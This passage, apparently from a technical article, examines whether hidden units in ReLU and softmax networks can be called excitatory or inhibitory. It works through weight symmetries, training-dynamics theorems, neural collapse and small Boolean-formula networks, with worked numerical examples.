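$$\text{ReLU}(z) = z + \text{ReLU}(-z)$$

The identity ReLU(*z*) = *z* + ReLU(−*z*) gives 3 = 3 + 0 when *z* is 3, and 0 = −2 + 2 when *z* is −2. So 1.5 ReLU(*x* − 2) equals 1.5 ReLU(2 − *x*) plus the linear term 1.5(*x* − 2). The outgoing weight is still 1.5, but the unit is now active when *x* is below 2 instead of above it.

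This assumes that no two units have the same boundary. If they do, only their combined bend shows in the output. For instance, 2 ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) equals 2*z* + ReLU(−*z*), which changes the weight on ReLU(−*z*) from −1 to +1.

To reverse a unit's active side, the rest of the network has to supply the missing linear term. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example where the linear terms of three units cancel, apart from a constant:

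$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2 - 1) - 6$$

$$\text{ReLU}(2 - x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 + 1) - 10$$

These two networks compute the same function. When both inputs are zero, both networks output −6, but all three hidden units are silent in the first network and active in the second. Every outgoing weight is 1 in both networks, so the signs agree even though the activity differs.

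Such cases are rare. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020) proved in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that if a network with one output has no redundant units, shared boundaries or cancellations of this kind, only reordering and positive rescaling leave its function unchanged. Ramakrishnan classified the equivalences for any number of outputs and showed that almost all weight settings allow only reordering and positive rescaling. But Petzka and colleagues point out that special cases can have effects even when they hold only approximately, and a trained network might come close to one.

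Units that are always on can also supply the linear term. When no input is negative, as with pixel brightness or the activations of an earlier ReLU layer, a unit with no negative incoming weights or bias is always on and acts as a linear unit. Gegenfurtner and colleagues work out that in a typical network with 784 inputs, ten outputs and one hidden layer, nine or fewer always-on units leave every other unit's active side fixed, while eleven allow any combination of active sides. Networks probably have few such units, since Petzka and colleagues found that about half of each unit's incoming weights were negative after training in a simple MNIST network.

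### Several hidden layers

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that one can often recover the weights of a deep ReLU network from its outputs, up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units, though a non-negligible share of networks have other sets of weights that give the same outputs. Gegenfurtner and colleagues bounded that share for networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs. With four units in each hidden layer and random weights, it is between 12% and 25%. With layers of 64 and 16 units, the sizes in the MNIST network that Yerrapati and colleagues examined, it is below one in 10¹⁸.

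That is reassuring for the signs of ReLU units, but training does not choose weights at random, and it can produce dead or duplicated units whose individual weights are not determined by the network's function. The theorems also compare networks on every possible input, including pixel patterns that don't resemble real images. Two networks that agree on all realistic images may still differ on other inputs, so their units' labels may differ in more cases than the theorems allow.

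The labels also depend on the number of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) demonstrates that networks with one and two hidden layers can compute the same function. One can see how by clipping a number *x* to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x))$$

The left side has one excitatory and one inhibitory unit in the same layer. On the right, one unit inhibits a second, which inhibits the output. Counting the signs of the outgoing weights would give one positive and one negative on the left, and two negatives on the right.

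### Softmax and the centring of class weights

The softmax allows another rewriting with any activation function. Adding a constant *a* to all of unit *j*'s outgoing class weights adds *a h_j* to every logit. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, so no probability changes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check with ten classes and 1,000 random hidden states. Across 100 rewritten versions, which also recombined the hidden values, the largest change in any probability was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

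A shift of 0.8 reduces all of unit S's weights to zero. The effect on P is more awkward for anyone who reads roles from raw weights:

| Version of P | Outgoing weight to class 1, 2, 3 | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5, −0.5, −0.4 | Mixed |
| Add 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0.1 | Never inhibitory |
| Subtract 1.5 | 0, −2.0, −1.9 | Never excitatory |
| Centred | 1.3, −0.7, −0.6 | Excitatory for class 1, inhibitory for classes 2 and 3 |

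All four versions give the same probabilities. The centred weights are the adjusted weights used earlier to assign roles. A unit's centred weights add up to zero across the classes, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Every unit with unequal class weights is therefore excitatory for some class and inhibitory for another, and the percentage of excitatory units in a classifier's last hidden layer is meaningful only for a named class.

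With two classes, the centred weights are equal and opposite, so each unit supports one class exactly as much as it opposes the other. With more classes, the centred weight averages over rivals and can hide differences among them. P is inhibitory for class 3, but its weight to class 3 is 0.1 higher than its weight to class 2, so it can help class 3 when class 2 is the main competitor. For example, if the network gives classes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 2%, 90% and 8%, a small increase in P's activation raises the probability of class 3 because it raises class 3's score relative to class 2's. The difference between two classes' weights is more useful than either centred weight for explaining why a network chose one class over the other on a particular input.

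The different rewritings affect the measures as follows:

| Measure | Tanh flip | Sigmoid flip | ReLU rescaling | Softmax shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of raw outgoing weight | Reverses | Reverses | Same | Can change |
| Sign of centred weight | Reverses | Reverses | Same | Same |
| Raw contribution | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Centred weight × (activation − mean activation) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
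| Dormancy score | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |

Only the product of the centred weight and the mean-subtracted activation stays the same under all four rewrites. (Reversing a ReLU unit's active side would change this product, because part of the unit's contribution would move to other units.) The function a network computes therefore determines how much a tanh or sigmoid unit moves a logit on each input, but not whether the unit is excitatory or inhibitory. For ReLU units, it usually determines both.

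### What training does to a unit's total class weight

Raw class weights contain a leftover from before training. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For one example, the gradient with respect to unit *j*'s weight to class *k* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{kj}} = (p_k - y_k)\,h_j$$

where *y_k* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the *y_k*, so the gradients across classes add up to zero. *The Z-loss* (2016) notes the same of the gradients with respect to the logits and attributes it to competition between the classes.

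Suppose class 1 is correct, the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the unit's activation is 2. The gradients for the unit's weights to the three classes are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step of gradient descent raises the weight to class 1 by 0.06 and lowers the other two by 0.04 and 0.02, so the sum of the three weights does not change.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this from the softmax symmetry. If moving the weights in some direction never changes the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves that these totals are the only quantities gradient descent always conserves in a softmax layer, in the limit of very small steps. If plain gradient descent had produced unit S, its total of −2.4 would come entirely from its random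 starting weights.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes this leftover. Kunin and colleagues trained one image classifier with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. These settings multiply the total by 0.99999 per step, so S's total would shrink from −2.4 to about −0.88 after 100,000 steps.

The optimiser Adam behaves differently because it adjusts the step size for each weight. In a simplified version that Marcotte and colleagues analyse, every weight moves by the same amount, and the sign of its gradient sets the direction. In the example above, one weight would go up by a step and two would go down, so the total would fall. With ten classes, a single example would push one weight up and nine down. A surplus of negative raw weights in a network trained with Adam could therefore be a by-product of the optimiser, and centring removes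 it.

### Splitting units and doing without negative weights

To make a network obey Dale's principle, one can split each mixed-sign unit into two copies with the same incoming weights:

$$v_{kj}h_j = \max(v_{kj}, 0)\,h_j + \min(v_{kj}, 0)\,h_j$$

At worst, this leads to the doubling that Hundrieser and colleagues mention. In the last hidden layer of a softmax classifier, this rewriting need not add any units, because adding 0.5 to P's class weights makes them all non-negative.

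Copying a unit can also create roles. Two copies of P with weights of 2.5 and −1.0 to class 1 together contribute the same amount to that class as the original P with a weight of 1.5, but one copy counts as excitatory and the other as inhibitory. Any count of excitatory and inhibitory units should therefore merge duplicates first.

Removing negative weights from the whole network restricts it much more. An ordinary network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Wang, Powell and colleagues prove in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that networks with only non-negative weights cannot do this, even with negative biases. The usual activation functions never decrease, so raising an input to such a network can never lower an output.

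Their counterexample is XOR, a function of two inputs that should be 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 if both or neither are. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), the target rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The network's output cannot fall, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. One negative outgoing weight fixes this in a network with three hidden units, for example:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

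Wang, Powell and colleagues suggest that their limits on what such networks can classify extend easily to problems with several classes. But this is not true of a classifier that compares logits. Give class A the logit ReLU(*x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₂) and class B the logit 2 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.5, so that every weight is non-negative:

| Inputs | Logit of A | Logit of B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
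| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2.5 | B |

The network solves XOR. Neither logit can fall when an input rises, but the difference between them can. The third hidden unit inhibits class A only by exciting class B.

### Networks with imposed unit types

Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, built the signs into the architecture. They replaced each hidden unit with a small circuit that computes the difference between two non-negative inputs. A positive difference activates the circuit's "On" output, and a negative difference activates its "Off" output. Both outputs are non-negative, and all connections from one layer to the next are excitatory. Inhibition occurs only inside the circuits, through separate inhibitory units.

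They compared these networks with ordinary ReLU networks that had either one unit per circuit or two, to match the two outputs. The test accuracies, averaged over ten training runs (five for Tiny ImageNet), were:

| Image collection | Ordinary, one unit per circuit | Ordinary, two units per circuit | On–off network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
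| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 54.1% | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 35.6% | 37.1% | 42.3% |

Fixed signs evidently did not worsen these networks' performance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the differences between the last two columns are well within the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, the on–off network is ahead by more than five percentage points.

It is less clear that fixed signs helped. The ordinary networks had neither fixed signs nor paired outputs, so the gain could come from the pairing alone. An on–off pair passes on information from both sides of its boundary, including the side an ordinary ReLU unit discards. The learning method probably doesn't explain the gain. Abel and Ullman used a local rule modelled on how synapses might learn, but the same architecture reached 56.4% on CIFAR-10 with standard training.

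Even in these networks, the labels "On" and "Off" are interchangeable, although the architecture determines which units are excitatory and which are inhibitory. Swapping a circuit's two inputs turns its On output into its Off output, and swapping the outgoing connections as well restores the original function.

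## What training theory predicts

Algebra alone can't show whether training will produce units with clear roles. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) prove that, for one simple kind of classifier, training leaves every hidden unit responding either only to the class it supports or to no training input.

### The two-class theorem

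The network has one layer of ReLU units and no biases. It has a single output, so each unit *j* has a list of incoming weights, *w_j*, but only one outgoing weight, *v_j*. A positive output means the positive class (label *y* = +1), and a negative output means the negative class (*y* = −1). A unit with a positive outgoing weight (a "positive unit") therefore excites the positive class and inhibits the negative one. A negative unit does the reverse.

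The theorem assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The starting weights must be very small and balanced, meaning that the absolute value of each unit's outgoing weight equals the Euclidean norm of its incoming weight vector. The cosine of the angle between any two inputs must be positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't. The smallest absolute value of these cosines is μ.

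Let *g_i* be the rate at which raising the output on input *i* would reduce the loss. It is positive for inputs of the positive class and negative for the others. Summing over the inputs that activate unit *j*, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = v_j \sum_i g_i x_i \qquad\qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = \sum_i g_i\,(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

So *v_j*² and the squared length of *w_j* always change at the same rate, and if they start equal, they stay equal. To change sign, *v_j* would have to pass through zero, and *w_j* would then be zero too. But the weights change more and more slowly as they shrink, so they never reach zero. The random starting weights therefore permanently determine whether a unit is positive or negative.

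Even when the two squares start out unequal, the difference between them stays constant. If *v_j*² starts out larger, *v_j* can never reach zero, but if it starts out smaller, *v_j* can pass through zero while *w_j* is nonzero, and the unit can switch between excitatory and inhibitory. In an ordinary network, *v_j*² usually starts out much smaller. For example, with 784 input pixels and starting weights of similar size in both layers, the squared length of *w_j* is about 784 times *v_j*².

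### How the units turn

While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and *g_i* is close to *y_i*. The direction of *w_j* then moves towards

$$\text{sign}(v_j) \sum_{i:\; w_j \cdot x_i > 0} y_i x_i$$

A positive unit turns towards the positive inputs that activate it and away from the negative ones. How fast it turns does not depend on its length, but its length grows at a rate proportional to its current length. A unit that starts very small therefore has plenty of time to turn before it is long enough to affect the output, so training first aligns the units and then fits the data.

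The correlations between inputs limit how a unit can change. Suppose a positive unit is at the threshold of responding to a positive input. Every other positive input that activates the unit pulls it towards this one, because the two inputs are positively correlated. Every negative input that activates the unit pushes it away, which also moves it towards the positive input. A positive unit can therefore start responding to positive inputs and stop responding to negative ones, but never the reverse.

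With *n* training inputs, a unit can go through at most *n* such changes. By the end of these changes, a positive unit either responds to every positive input and no negative ones, or is dead. The same holds for negative units with the classes swapped. Both outcomes last for the rest of training, and a dead unit stays dead because it has no gradient.

Min, Mallada and Vidal also bound the time this takes. If *a* inputs currently activate a unit, its next change comes within a time of order 1/(*a*√μ). Summing 1/*a* as *a* falls from *n* to 1 gives roughly log *n*, so the whole process takes at most a constant times log *n* / √μ.

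A unit that starts out responding to at least one input of its own class can't die, because it can't stop responding to that input. A positive unit with a random initial direction has at least a 50% chance of starting out this way. With ten positive units, the chance that at least one survives is therefore at least 99.9%.

### An example in two dimensions

For example, two positive inputs, *x*₁ = (1, 0) and *x*₂ = (2, 1), and one negative input, *x*₃ = (−1, 1), meet the correlation condition. They lie at angles of 0°, 27° and 135°. An input activates a unit if the angle between the input and the unit's weight vector is less than 90°.

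A positive unit that starts at 130° responds only to *x*₃, the input it ought to ignore. It then turns clockwise:

| Angle of the unit | What happens | Sum that the unit turns towards |
|---|---|---|
| 130° | Only *x*₃ activates the unit | (1, −1) |
| 117° | *x*₂ starts to activate it | (3, 0) |
| 90° | *x*₁ starts to activate it | (4, 0) |
| 45° | *x*₃ stops activating it | (3, 1) |
| 18° | The unit settles in the direction of *x*₁ + *x*₂ | (3, 1) |

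A positive unit that starts at 140° also responds only to *x*₃ and turns away from it, but anticlockwise. At 225° it stops responding to *x*₃. No other input activates it there, so it is dead, although it started 10° from a unit that becomes excitatory.

If the starting direction is random, a positive unit has a 37.5% chance of ending up dead, and a negative unit about 43%. These probabilities depend on the data. With one more negative input at (−1, −0.5), the inputs would surround the origin, so every direction would be within 90° of at least one of them and no unit could die.

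### The test on handwritten digits

Min, Mallada and Vidal tested the prediction by training a network with 50 hidden units to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. They drew the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ and did not balance them. Pixel values are never negative, so no two raw images can have a negative correlation. They therefore subtracted the average image from every image, after which most pairs met the condition.

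By about 2,000 iterations, the positive units pointed closely towards the sum of the centred images of one digit, and the negative units towards the sum for the other digit. After about 3,000 iterations, the weights began to grow and the loss fell. The alignment then weakened. Min, Mallada and Vidal suspect this is because some units also had to fit images from the other class, since some pairs of images break the condition. At iteration 15,000, the average incoming weights of each group still looked like the average image of its digit.

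This supports the account of early training quite well and the account of later training less well. Centring also makes the two targets exact opposites, because all the centred images sum to zero. The test measured the direction of the units, whereas the theorem is about how many units respond to only one digit.

The theorem also requires far smaller starting weights than this experiment used. Their scale must be at most of order

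$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{h}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n \log n}{\sqrt{\mu}}\right)$$

where *h* is the number of hidden units. For only 100 inputs and μ = 0.1, the exponential is about 10⁻⁶³², ignoring constant factors. The digits test suggests that alignment can happen under much looser conditions than the proof needs.

### Ordinary starting weights, steps and depth

A common starting scale for ReLU networks with 784 inputs is about 0.05, or 50,000 times larger than in the digits test. Large starting weights can lead to "lazy" training, in which the network fits the data while its weights hardly move. Most units then keep responding to the same inputs as before training (Wang and Ma, 2023, *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*). A positive unit would keep responding to whatever mixture of classes it started with, so its activations would not match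 the sign of its outgoing weight.

According to *Get rich quick* (2024), lazy training occurs even with small initial weights if those in the first layer are sufficiently larger than those in the second. Which layers are trained also matters. When Min, Mallada and Vidal fixed the outgoing weights at 1 or −1 and trained only the first layer, the separate phases of aligning and fitting disappeared.

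The assumption of infinitely small steps looks less important. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies ordinary training steps on one example at a time. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the units first turned towards one of two opposite directions, depending on the sign of their outgoing weight. They were well aligned from step 4,340, and the error fell below one millionth at step 6,440. However, the network was trained on a regression task, to reproduce a known function of random inputs, so the result provides little evidence about classes.

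A bigger gap in the theory concerns networks with more than two layers. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a tutorial that covers early alignment, describes the extension to these networks as "widely open".

### Classes that are hard to tell apart

The correlation condition is very strict, and weakening it changes the result. When Min, Mallada and Vidal trained networks on two nearly orthogonal inputs of the same class, alignment took longer, and one unit still responded to only one of the inputs after 21,000 iterations. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) studies exactly orthogonal inputs. Under its assumptions, the network still splits into positive units that respond only to positive inputs and negative units that respond only to negative ones.

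Wang and Ma analysed a case where all positive inputs are identical, all negative inputs are identical, and the angle between the two is small. Positive inputs are somewhat more common. The outgoing weights are fixed, so no unit can change sign. Early in training, between 21% and 29% of all units become living positive units, between 7.5% and 20.5% become living negative ones, and the rest, at least half, die.

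Up to this point the result resembles the two-class theorem, but the living units then change what they respond to:

| Stage | Living positive units respond to | Living negative units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Both classes | Negative class only |
| Middle | Positive class only | Negative class only |
| Final | Positive class only | Both classes |

The middle stage is the clean split described by the theorem, but here it is temporary. In Wang and Ma's numerical example, the angle is 12° and positive inputs are four times as common as negative ones. For a long time the network classifies every input as positive, with 80% accuracy. Its accuracy reaches 100% before the middle stage begins.

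Their formulas also give the size of the inhibitory units' final effect. If there are half as many living negative units as positive ones, each negative unit responds to positive inputs about 32% as strongly as to negative inputs. Together, the negative units cancel about 24% of the positive units' contribution on positive inputs. Removing the negative units would make the network more confident about positive inputs, but it would then misclassify every negative input, or at least have no evidence for the negative class. Wang and Ma saw similar stages when they added random noise to the inputs.

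The signs and the dead units still occur in this harder case, but exclusive responses do not. Real image classes are rarely as well separated as the theorem requires, so overlapping responses are more likely in practice.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a unit has one outgoing weight per class. Balance constrains only the combined length of these weights relative to that of the incoming weights, so an individual outgoing weight can change sign during training.

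Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. Each unit ends up responding to every training input of one class and to no others. For *K* classes, its outgoing weights approach the proportions *K* − 1 for its own class and −1 for each of the rest, or 2, −1 and −1 with three classes. Every unit therefore excites one class and inhibits all the others equally. Unit P in the four-unit example comes close to this pattern, but Q, which responds to two classes and suppresses the third, would not occur.

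The proof needs stronger assumptions than the two-class version. Each unit must lean towards one class at the start, and its outgoing weights must be close to the final pattern, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 for three classes and 0.94 for ten. Random initial weights would almost never satisfy this for ten classes. Min, Zhu and Vidal point out that one could instead start each unit from a training input and its label.

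The data condition also gets harder to meet as classes are added. Two classes can point in opposite directions, but with ten, the best possible arrangement has a cosine of −1/9 between every pair. Even then, if all inputs have the same length, the proof requires a cosine of at least about 0.73 between any two inputs of the same class. Min, Zhu and Vidal believe this extra condition is unnecessary in practice.

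In a network trained on the digits 0, 1 and 2, again after centring the images, the hidden activations were almost entirely three-dimensional. Keeping only three dimensions gave an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the raw images. This would be expected if the units had formed three groups, one for each digit.

### Neural collapse

Another line of research concerns the end of training in deep networks. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies almost all its training images correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images of the same class become nearly identical, and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. The class weights also become proportional to the centred class means, a property they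 call self-duality. They named the whole phenomenon neural collapse.

Self-duality links a unit's weights directly to its activations:

$$v_{kj} = \alpha\,(\mu_{kj} - \mu_j)$$

Here *μ_kj* is the mean activation of unit *j* on class *k*, *μ_j* is its mean over all classes, and α is a positive constant shared by all units and classes. A unit's weight to a class therefore has the same sign as *μ_kj* − *μ_j*, so the unit is excitatory for exactly the classes on which it is more active than its average. The weights already sum to zero across classes and need no centring. One could read a unit's role from either its weights or its activations.

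The gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives an idea of why this happens. Suppose the classes are equally common, and on every example the network gives each wrong class the same probability *q*. The correct class then gets 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*. Averaging the gradient step for *v_kj* over one example per class gives a change proportional to

$$(K-1)\,q\,\mu_{kj} - q\sum_{m \neq k}\mu_{mj} = Kq\,(\mu_{kj} - \mu_j)$$

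Every step then adds a multiple of the centred class mean. For P in the four-unit example, with *q* = 0.1, the step for class 1 is proportional to 0.2 × 2.0 − 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.38, which equals 3 × 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.733). Weight decay gradually removes what is left of the random starting weights.

Real errors are not this evenly spread, and the activations change during training. Papyan and colleagues therefore prove instead that if the activations have fully collapsed and the class means are equally spaced, the weights that separate the classes by the widest margin are self-dual. Gradient descent on fixed activations tends towards those weights.

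The four-unit example shows what self-duality allows:

| Unit | Mean activation minus overall mean, class 1, 2, 3 | Centred weight to class 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.27, −0.63, −0.63 | 1.30, −0.70, −0.60 |
| Q | −1.07, 0.63, 0.43 | −1.17, 0.53, 0.63 |
| R | 0, 0, 0 | 0.90, −0.40, −0.50 |
| S | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

P and Q fit the theory well. R doesn't, because a unit that is equally inactive on every class should have no class weights. Weight decay would eventually remove them, since an inactive unit gets almost no gradient to keep its outgoing weights from shrinking. S fits only after centring, and in a fully collapsed network its raw weights would also be zero.

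Under self-duality, the average of any unit's mean-subtracted contribution to a class, on that class's own inputs, is

$$v_{kj}(\mu_{kj} - \mu_j) = \alpha\,(\mu_{kj} - \mu_j)^2$$

A square is never negative, so on average no unit works against the correct class.

Neural collapse doesn't determine how many classes a unit excites. With three classes, a unit with mean activations of 3, 0 and 0 excites one class, while a unit with mean activations of 0, 3 and 3 excites two. Both are compatible with self-duality. The theorem of Min, Zhu and Vidal allows only the first kind, so finding many units of the second kind in a trained network would count against that theorem's description but not against neural collapse.

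### How close trained networks come

Papyan and colleagues tested three deep architectures on seven image datasets. To measure self-duality, they scaled the class weights and the centred class means to the same overall length and calculated the distance between them. This distance fell during training. They trained every network using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, on classes of equal size.

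Other training recipes can give quite different results. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of image classifier on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 3,888 runs, varying the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The table gives the distance between the weights and the class means for one standard setup on Fashion-MNIST and for each optimiser's best run. A distance of 0 means the two are exactly proportional, and about 1.41 means they are unrelated. The cosines are calculated from the distances.

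| Optimiser | Weight decay | Standard setup: distance (cosine) | Best run: distance (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Part of the gradient | 0.35 (0.94) | 0.13 (0.99) |
| SGDW | Separate step | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.10 (0.995) |
| Adam | Part of the gradient | 0.29 (0.96) | 0.17 (0.99) |
| AdamW | Separate step | 0.78 (0.70) | 0.49 (0.88) |

(The paper's written formula also divides by the number of classes and units, but the reported values start near 1.41, which fits the undivided distance.)

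These distances don't measure how often a weight and its centred class mean have the same sign. If both were normally distributed around zero, their signs would differ about 11% of the time at a cosine of 0.94 and about 26% of the time at 0.70. These figures are rough because ReLU activations are often far from normally distributed. Most mismatches would involve small weights, where the unit's role is unclear anyway.

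The AdamW figures probably overstate the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each unit's class weights were from summing to zero, and this gap grew during training under AdamW. They prove that a simplified version of AdamW behaves this way whenever there are more than two classes. Across 399 runs, the gap explained about 73% of the variation in the self-duality distance. Centring the weights removes the gap, so centred weights might match the activations considerably better.

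Training with AdamW for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 200 barely changed the self-duality distance. Without weight decay, no optimiser came close to collapse in runs of practical length.

Zhao and colleagues also shifted the weight decay gradually from AdamW's separate step into the gradient, as in Adam, while keeping the total amount the same. Self-duality improved steadily, but accuracy on held-out images stayed almost the same. A training detail that makes little difference to accuracy can therefore affect how well a unit's role can be identified from its activations.

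## Small networks whose every unit can be inspected

In a network with a few dozen hidden units, researchers who know the rule behind the labels can work out what each unit does from its weights. Several such networks started from ordinary random weights, so they also show whether excitatory and inhibitory units appear without the special conditions the theorems require.

### An OR of eight ANDs

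Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 ReLU hidden units and one output. Each input is on (1) or off (0). They divided the inputs at random into eight pairs, and the correct answer is True if both members of at least one pair are on. For example, inputs 3 and 11 form a pair, so any pattern with both on is True. The 30,000 training patterns had between two and six inputs on, and True and False were equally likely.

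A positive output means True and a negative output means False. A unit with a positive outgoing weight therefore excites True. Adler and colleagues call such a unit a "positive witness" and one with a negative outgoing weight a "negative witness".

In the positive units, the two members of each pair have almost identical incoming weights, and the bias is negative. Such a unit roughly computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - b)$$

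With *b* = 1, its activation is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which is an AND.

The network has twice as many hidden units as pairs, enough for each pair to have its own unit, but the trained network does not separate the pairs this way. Unit 4 responds to four different pairs, and six units (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15) respond to the pair of inputs 3 and 11. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds arrangements in which pairs share units because there are many more of them than arrangements with a separate unit for each pair.

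Sharing hidden units between pairs causes false alarms. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, so the correct output is False when only those two are on. But units 0 and 4 have positive weights from both inputs, so they become active and push the output towards True.

Unit 3, a negative unit, cancels this. Its weights from inputs 3 and 4 are both positive, so it is strongly active when both are on, but its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs, so that genuine pair hardly activates it. The table shows the effect with invented round numbers. Every positive unit has incoming weights of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Unit 3 has weights of 1, 1 and −1 from inputs 3, 4 and 11, no bias, and an outgoing weight of −2.

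| Inputs on | Active positive units | Their contribution | Activation of unit 3 | Its contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 (True) |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 4 | +2 | 2 | −4 | −2 (False) |

The other negative units follow the same pattern, usually with opposite weights from the two members of a pair. They in effect detect broken pairs, because one member alone can activate them but both together cancel out.

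Unit 2 does almost nothing, so this network has something like all three roles. But Adler and colleagues judged unit 2 by its weights and did not measure how often it was active.

This network needs negative units partly because it was designed without an output bias. With only positive outgoing weights, its output could never fall below zero, so it could never give False a probability above 50%.

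The incoming weights also provide a check on this reading. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of these weights and matched each input with the one whose values correlated most closely with its own across the hidden units. When there was enough training data for the network to learn the task well, this almost always recovered all the pairs. Taking absolute values matters because the two inputs in a pair have weights of the same sign in positive units and opposite signs in negative ones.

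Even a convincing description of a unit may not be the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a small network trained on XOR and found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, an average of about 536 ways of assigning logical operations to the units agreed with the units' activations. This ambiguity does not extend to the sign of a unit's outgoing weight, which can be read directly from the network.

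### What sets the number of negative units

In a larger set of experiments, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs, up to 64 hidden units and an output bias. The formulas were ORs of 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs, and half of the training examples were True. About half of the hidden units ended up with positive outgoing weights, regardless of the number of clauses.

The balance of the classes appears to strongly affect how many units are negative. Adler and colleagues mention that very few units are negative when 90% of the training examples are True, but they give no details of those experiments. They point out that a True example never lowers an outgoing weight and a False example never raises one.

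Under cross-entropy loss, each True example pushes a hidden unit's outgoing weight up in proportion to (1 − *p*)*h*, and each False example pushes it down in proportion to *ph*, where *p* is the predicted probability of True and *h* is the unit's activation. Early in training, *p* is about 0.5. If a unit is equally active on both classes and 90% of examples are True, the average upward push is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 times its activation. Once the output bias has raised *p* to 0.9, the average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. By then, many small negative weights may already have become positive.

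With balanced classes, an even split may mean very little, because random starting weights are positive about half the time anyway. The experiments with more than one output fit this explanation fairly well. Adler and colleagues gave networks with 32 hidden units two or three outputs, each with its own formula of eight clauses:

| Outputs | Test patterns with every output correct | Units with negative weights to all outputs | Number expected from random signs |
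|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 95.1% | 3 or 4 | 4 |

With two outputs and random signs, 12 or more such units would occur about 8% of the time, so neither count is far from chance. Adler and colleagues argue instead that the single-output networks have more negative units than necessary, since the three-output network works with so few. Both could be true. Comparing each unit's sign before and after training would help settle the question, but they report only the final signs.

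Most of the remaining units have a large positive weight to one output and a much smaller weight to any other, so each mainly affects the output for one formula. The units with negative weights to every output act as shared negative witnesses. They are useful here because each output is a separate yes-or-no decision, and several can be True at once. They would be less useful in an ordinary softmax classifier, where a unit that lowers every logit equally has no effect, like unit S in the four-unit example.

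### How much the negative units do

The importance of negative units varies a lot between tasks. When every clause has four inputs, the commonest useful pattern in the negative units is three negative weights and one positive weight. Adler and colleagues give the example of weights −1, −1, −1 and +2 with a bias of +1:

| Inputs of the clause that are on | Activation |
|---|---|
| All four | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 |
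| All except one with a negative weight | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 |
| All except the one with the positive weight | 1 − 3 = −2, so 0 |
| None | 1 |

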